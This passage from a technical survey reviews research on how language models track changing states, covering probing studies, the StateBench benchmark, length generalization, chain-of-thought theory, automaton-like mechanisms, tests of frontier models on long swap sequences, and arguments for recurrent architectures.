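Tracking the state becomes more useful when a model is fine-tuned on sequences of actions. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B to write plans for two standard puzzles: Blocksworld, where a robot arm stacks blocks into a given arrangement, and Logistics, where an aeroplane delivers packages. The training texts gave the goal, the starting state and the actions, but not the states in between. On new problems of the same size, the models reached the goal about 99% of the time.

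Linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether a proposed next action was allowed, but they were much less consistent on individual facts about the state. In Blocksworld, they always detected whether the arm was empty but often failed to identify which block was on which. In Logistics, the location of a package was the hardest fact to decode. Emami and colleagues conclude that the models had only partially recovered the world model.

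Some of this unevenness may come from the probes. The arm is empty about half the time, but a given block is rarely on top of another given block, and rare facts are harder for a probe to learn. The unevenness might also reflect retrieval. The text usually states which block went where, and a model that can look this up has less need to copy it into its current activation. Emami and colleagues did not edit the activations, so we don't know which of these facts the models use.

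The kind of training data affected the models' output much more than the probe results. Models trained on random actions gave every allowed action a higher probability than every forbidden one in about 81% of test cases, compared with about 9% for models trained on efficient plans, but probes could separate allowed from forbidden actions in both. As with the chess models, training on good moves seems to teach a model to give many legal moves low probability, even when its activations distinguish them from illegal ones. The probes for allowed actions also kept working on problems with six to ten blocks, which was more than the models had seen in training, while the models' planning rapidly got worse. Models trained on efficient plans reached the goal 59% of the time with six blocks and 6% with ten.

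Programs should be an even better place to look for updating, because a variable's value often appears nowhere in the text. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested six models on Python programs that change a variable. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe found the right one about six to nine times as often as guessing among the candidate values would. But the model often ranked the right value second, and the probe never did better than the scores the model gives to its possible answers. So the models had partly worked out the right value, and their output scores reflected this, but a wrong value still scored higher.

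The results on realistic code were weaker. For four code models, a probe for a variable's final value did no better than guessing among the values in the prompt. In another test, probes recovered a function's input at 13 to 16 times the chance rate, but its output at only 3 to 5 times. The models made too few mistakes in that test for a firm conclusion, and some of the study's data and code are not public. Still, the pattern resembles the results for boxes, where probes recovered what the text states much more easily than what follows from it.

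### Newer and larger models

All of these results come from models well behind the current frontier. BART and T5 date from around 2019. Most of the evidence about remove tags comes from CodeLlama-13B, released in 2023, and the swap experiments used models with 3 to 12 billion weights. The largest model that Tang and colleagues probed was Llama-3.1-70B. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which did well on the stories, are from 2024.

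Newer models may not work the same way. Llama-3.1-70B failed less often than CodeLlama on every kind of removal text, and almost never on objects that come back. Either the same tag causes fewer errors in a larger model, or a larger model also has a better method. The three removal tests need no access to activations, so anyone could run them on a frontier model. But passing would show only that the model doesn't rely on a crude global tag, because a model that retrieved the right sentences in the right order would also pass. A long chain of swaps in which no sentence names an object would be more informative, especially if the model had to answer without writing out the intermediate states.

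## How long can models keep track, and does writing out the steps help?

Testing a model on sequences longer than any in its training data is a good way to find out whether it has learned to update the state after every event or has learned a method fitted to the training lengths. Updating after every event works on ten thousand events as well as on ten, but there is no reason to expect a fitted method to work on longer sequences. The transformers that Li, Guo and Andreas trained on permutations, for example, got much worse once the sequences were a little longer than those in training.

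How the accuracy falls is also informative, because a general procedure can make mistakes too. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple model of this. Suppose a network gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error. It then gets t steps right with probability pᵗ, and the length at which its success rate falls to s is

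H = ln s / ln p.

A model that is 99% accurate at each step can complete 69 steps without error about half the time, and at 99.9% accuracy this rises to 693 steps. An imperfect general procedure should therefore get worse gradually as sequences get longer. A collapse just past the longest training sequence suggests a method fitted to the training range, although it can also have a simpler cause, such as position numbers higher than any the network has seen.

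### One program at four levels

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* presents StateBench, a benchmark whose problems have 8 to 64,000 assignments at each of the four levels of difficulty described earlier. All four versions of a problem come from one source program, so they have the same number of variables and change them in the same places. The source program mostly swaps variables using a temporary one, but sometimes overwrites a variable with a new value.

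Suppose that a = 3, b = 7 and t = 5, and that values wrap round at 10. One swap of a and b then becomes:

| Level | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | `t = a` | `a = b` | `b = t` |
| Self-incremented | `t = t + 8` | `a = a + 4` | `b = b + 6` |
| Overwritten | `t = 3` | `a = 7` | `b = 3` |
| Constant | `t = 5` | `a = 3` | `b = 7` |

The first three versions all end with a = 7 and b = 3, but they require different amounts of work. To find a in the overwritten version, a model needs only the last line that assigns it. In the self-incremented version, it needs every addition to a since the last overwrite, but it can ignore b. In the swapped version, it needs the value b held, which may depend on any other variable. The source contains at most 64 plain overwrites, however long it is, so overwrites rarely break these chains of dependencies. The problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16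 variables, and those with 2 or 4 have too few to reach the full difficulty of the top level.

### Models trained on the task itself

The researchers trained models with 275 million weights on problems with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on problems with up to 64,000. Transformers learned to track constant and overwritten variables well at the training lengths. Beyond 256 assignments, transformers without position encodings got worse immediately, while those with a common kind of position encoding stayed accurate up to roughly ten times the training length. Transformers didn't fully learn to track swapped variables, even at the training lengths.

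Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent network, stayed perfect on the first three levels. It also learned to track swapped variables at the training lengths. The version without negative eigenvalues got worse as soon as inputs exceeded those lengths, while the version with them didn't get worse until about ten times the training length. Hybrid models, which combine attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, did about as well as Gated DeltaNet alone.

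The theoretical limits described earlier don't explain all of these failures. A general solution exists for transformers on constant variables and for Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues on swapped variables, but training didn't produce it in either case.

### Pretrained and frontier models

Pretrained models did worse than models trained on the task. The researchers tested Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion weights, and a hybrid version of the same size. Each problem offered five possible final states, so guessing is right 20% of the time. Both models did well on constant variables and reached about 90% on overwritten ones, with lower accuracy on longer inputs. On swapped variables, they did no better than guessing at any length.

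The wording of the problems made a large difference. The researchers wrote every problem in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet instructions and descriptions of people moving between rooms. Small models were almost perfect on constant variables in the easiest format, which hides statements about "magic numbers" in unrelated text, but they were close to chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet instructions. The magic-number format comes from an established benchmark, so the models may have seen similar text in training. The results above use each model's best format, which makes the failure on swapped variables more convincing.

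The researchers also tested four proprietary models from September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to write out the final state instead of choosing it from a list. All four did well on constant and overwritten variables, but their accuracy on self-incremented and swapped variables fell as the input got longer, reaching chance at between about 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

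The researchers call these models reasoning models but do not report how much reasoning they allowed or whether the models could run code, which matters because a short Python script would solve every problem. The results therefore don't show how much the models can track internally, and they may not show what the models can do with enough written reasoning either.

### How often one step changes the answer

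StateBench explains the gap between the levels with a measure called sensitivity. For a string x of zeros and ones, the sensitivity of a function f is the number of positions where changing the digit changes f(x). Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, because changing any digit changes the answer. For a program, StateBench counts the steps at which a different value could affect the final output. If a program sets `x = 4` and later `x = 2`, changing the 4 has no effect, but in a chain of additions every step matters. The median share of steps that matter is 0.08 for constant and overwritten variables and about 0.75 for the two harder levels.

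Even within the hardest level, models did worse on problems with higher sensitivity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recounts Hahn and Rofin's explanation that a transformer can represent a highly sensitive function only with weights so finely tuned that small changes ruin the result, so training rarely finds them for long inputs. Presenting the training problems in order of increasing sensitivity made little or no difference to most of the StateBench models.

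The researchers then measured sensitivity in CruxEval, a collection of Python functions with inputs and outputs. Many of these programs had very high sensitivity, and many had very low sensitivity. The researchers infer that understanding real code often requires the harder kinds of tracking. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the upper levels are linked to how sensitivity grows with length, and a short function can be highly sensitive simply because it uses the result of every line.

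### A separate solution for each length

A model could also do well at every training length without having one method for all of them. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) looked for this by measuring how much training data different networks need. Their main task is adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some m. They used three kinds of training data, which they illustrate with the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 and m = 5:

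- **Answer only.** The network reads the sequence and outputs 0.
- **Steps after the input.** The network reads the whole sequence, then writes the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.
- **Steps alongside the input.** The network outputs each running total as soon as it reads the corresponding number.

For each combination of network, task and format, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task almost perfectly. This took more than 200,000 training runs. The table shows the number of examples needed for m = 5 and a mixture of lengths from 2 to 20.

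| Network | Steps after the input | Steps alongside the input |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 6 layers | 1,700 | 2 million |
| LSTM | 68,100 | 80 |
| Dense state-space model | Not learned | 10 |

Written steps help the transformer because it can look back at them. The recurrent networks do badly when the steps come after the input because they must store the whole sequence before writing any steps. With answers only, the transformer failed to learn even the parity task for lengths up to 20, a task an LSTM learned from 64 examples.

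Ebrahimi and colleagues then compared the data needed to learn all lengths together with the data needed to train a separate network for each length:

κ = (sum of examples for separate networks) / (examples for one network).

If a network learns one method for all lengths, examples of one length help with the others, and κ is well above 1. Recurrent networks had such a κ with answers only or with steps alongside the input. For transformers, κ was around 1 or lower in every format. With steps after the input, it was 0.28, so one transformer for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as separate transformers for each length combined. The researchers conclude that transformers learn largely separate solutions that compete with each other. Networks with a high κ were also the ones that kept working beyond the training lengths.

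The measure is indirect because it counts examples and doesn't examine the mechanism. When the steps are written after the input, a transformer also has to find the input number that belongs to each running total. That number is always the same distance back if every sequence has 20 numbers, but the distance changes if the length varies. So some of the extra data may have gone into learning where to look, and the rule for updating the total may well be shared across lengths.

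### From one deep computation to many shallow ones

Researchers call written intermediate steps a chain of thought. To see what these steps do, suppose Ann, Ben and Cat are in rooms 1, 2 and 3. We can write this state as ABC, their initials in room order.

| Event | State to write | What the model has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben swap rooms | BAC | ABC and the first swap |
| Ben and Cat swap rooms | CAB | BAC and the second swap |
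| Ann and Cat swap rooms | ACB | CAB and the third swap |

A model that answers immediately has to combine all three swaps within its layers. If it writes out the state after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time. It may need most of its layers to work out "BAC", but once written, "BAC" enters the first layer as input at the next position, so all the layers are available for the second swap. The depth needed for each step no longer grows with the number of swaps, but the model has to run once for every token it writes.

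Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe the written tokens as a kind of recurrent state. They prove that transformers can simulate any system with finitely many states, including permutations of five objects, if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. They also prove that transformers gain little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of that length. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design.

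Amiri and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of written steps needed by transformers in which each attention head looks at only one position. These transformers can track systems like overwritten variables without writing any steps, but for parity and anything harder, the number of steps has to grow in proportion to the length of the input. In the proof, they fix some of the input digits so that each activation depends on only a few of the remaining digits. If there are too few written steps, fixing some more digits determines all of the steps and therefore the transformer's answer, even though many digits can still vary. The transformer then can't compute parity, because changing any one of those digits changes the correct answer.

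Real attention can average over many positions, so the proof doesn't strictly apply, but the experiments agree with it fairly well. On parity problems with up to 500 digits, transformers succeeded when they wrote the running parity after every digit, and also when they wrote it only after about every third digit. Writing meaningless dots instead helped much less, even when there were more dots than digits. So the content of the steps matters more than the extra computing time. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also derives a guarantee on learning parity that is much better with written steps than without.

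### An automaton in the last layers

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined what a transformer learns when it writes out every state. The main task used A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. The model read a sequence of these permutations and then wrote the state after each one.

Activation patching showed that most of the computation took place in the MLPs of the last few layers. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs of a previous state and a next permutation, and 60 of these lead to each new state. Many neurons in the last layer fired mainly for pairs that led to one particular state, and they raised that state's score. This let the researchers assign 90% of that layer's neurons to a state.

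They also found that pairs leading to the same state activated almost identical sets of neurons, while pairs leading to different states activated almost entirely different sets. This is how a finite automaton behaves, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. The rule could be just a memorised table of 3,600 entries, but a model that applies such a table repeatedly can handle sequences it has never seen.

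Editing the written states provides good causal evidence without artificial activations. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest state with a wrong one, the model gave the correct next state only 1.7% of the time. Wrong states further back had almost no effect. The model evidently relies on the last state it wrote, so one mistake makes the later states wrong too. Training on texts with such mistakes raised accuracy to 89.6%, apparently because the model learned to recover the true previous state from its activations at earlier positions.

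Despite this mechanism, the model's accuracy fell quickly on inputs longer than those it was trained on. After training on up to 20 permutations, it got 99% of sequences entirely right at length 20, 52.7% at length 23, 8.8% at length 25 and none at length 30. An LSTM got every sequence right at all of these lengths. A small, constant error rate per step would produce a much slower decline. The update rule doesn't depend on length, so a likely cause is that the model can't find the next permutation in a longer input. This might also explain the low κ for transformers with written steps. Zhang and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they found that the neurons became less precise during the last few steps.

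### A thousand swaps

Large models also depend heavily on written steps. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) tested a model with 27 billion weights on sequences of permutations of five objects. Without visible reasoning, the model got only 3 of 100 sequences of two permutations right, and it usually repeated the latest permutation as its answer. With written steps, it got 96 of 100 right, as well as all 50 sequences of 32 permutations. At 256 permutations, it got every state right in one sequence out of four.

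Lee then tested ten models on stories in which five people swap rooms up to 1,000 times. The models could reason in writing, and the prompt told them not to run code or use tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five of the longest stories. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and the other four models, including GPT-6 Luna, solved none. One story happened to end with everyone back where they started, so a model could get it right by ignoring the swaps.

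Five stories are too few for a precise ranking, but they show that some current models can follow 1,000 swaps. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could keep a running sum for over 2,100 steps when it reasoned in writing, but a sum is easier to track. Opus 5.5 is also one of the models that fell to chance on StateBench. In StateBench's notation, 1,000 swaps would take 3,000 assignments, or very roughly 50,000 tokens, which is within the range where Opus 5.5 failed. The tests differ in wording and number of variables, but how much the models reasoned could easily explain the different results.

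The amount of writing grew roughly as the theory suggests. Sonnet used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap at each length. Nemotron-3-Ultra solved nearly all the shorter stories but reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every story with 1,000 swaps.

Lee also had models only list who swapped with whom, while an ordinary program worked out the result. All seven models tested this way at every length, including Luna, solved every story. For Sonnet, this cut the median time for 1,000 swaps from 136 to 10 seconds. So the models that had failed could read each swap correctly but had trouble keeping track of the state.

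But writing a state down doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Mozer and colleagues describe a game in which Gemini 3 had to think of a number and tell a player whether to guess higher or lower. It chose 42 in its written reasoning, but when the player guessed 42, it answered "lower".

### The case for recurrence

Mozer and colleagues regard writing out reasoning as an inefficient workaround for a flaw in the architecture. It takes up space in the context window, and it seems excessive for small inferences that people make automatically. In one of their examples, a man takes his fishing pole to "the bank". A transformer may work out that this is a river bank, but only in a middle layer, so the early layers can't use that conclusion when they process later words. When asked whether he will find a cash machine there, the model may fall back on the more common meaning of "bank".

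They therefore argue for building recurrence into language models. Repeating a transformer's layers several times isn't enough, because a long enough sequence still needs more depth than this adds. The model has to pass the state to the next position, either from deep layers back to shallow ones or within the same layer.

Unrestricted recurrence slows training because each position can be computed only after the one before it. Mozer and colleagues suggest training a model as an ordinary transformer first and adding recurrence later, or updating the state once per sentence instead of once per token. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues avoids most of the problem because it can perform swaps and still train in parallel.

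StateBench gives reason to doubt that a better architecture will be enough. The 7-billion-weight hybrid has layers of this kind, with negative eigenvalues, but after ordinary pretraining it was still at chance on swapped variables, even in the shortest problems. Much smaller hybrids learned to follow swaps when trained on them. Recurrence lets a network update a state internally, but the training data also has to reward learning how.
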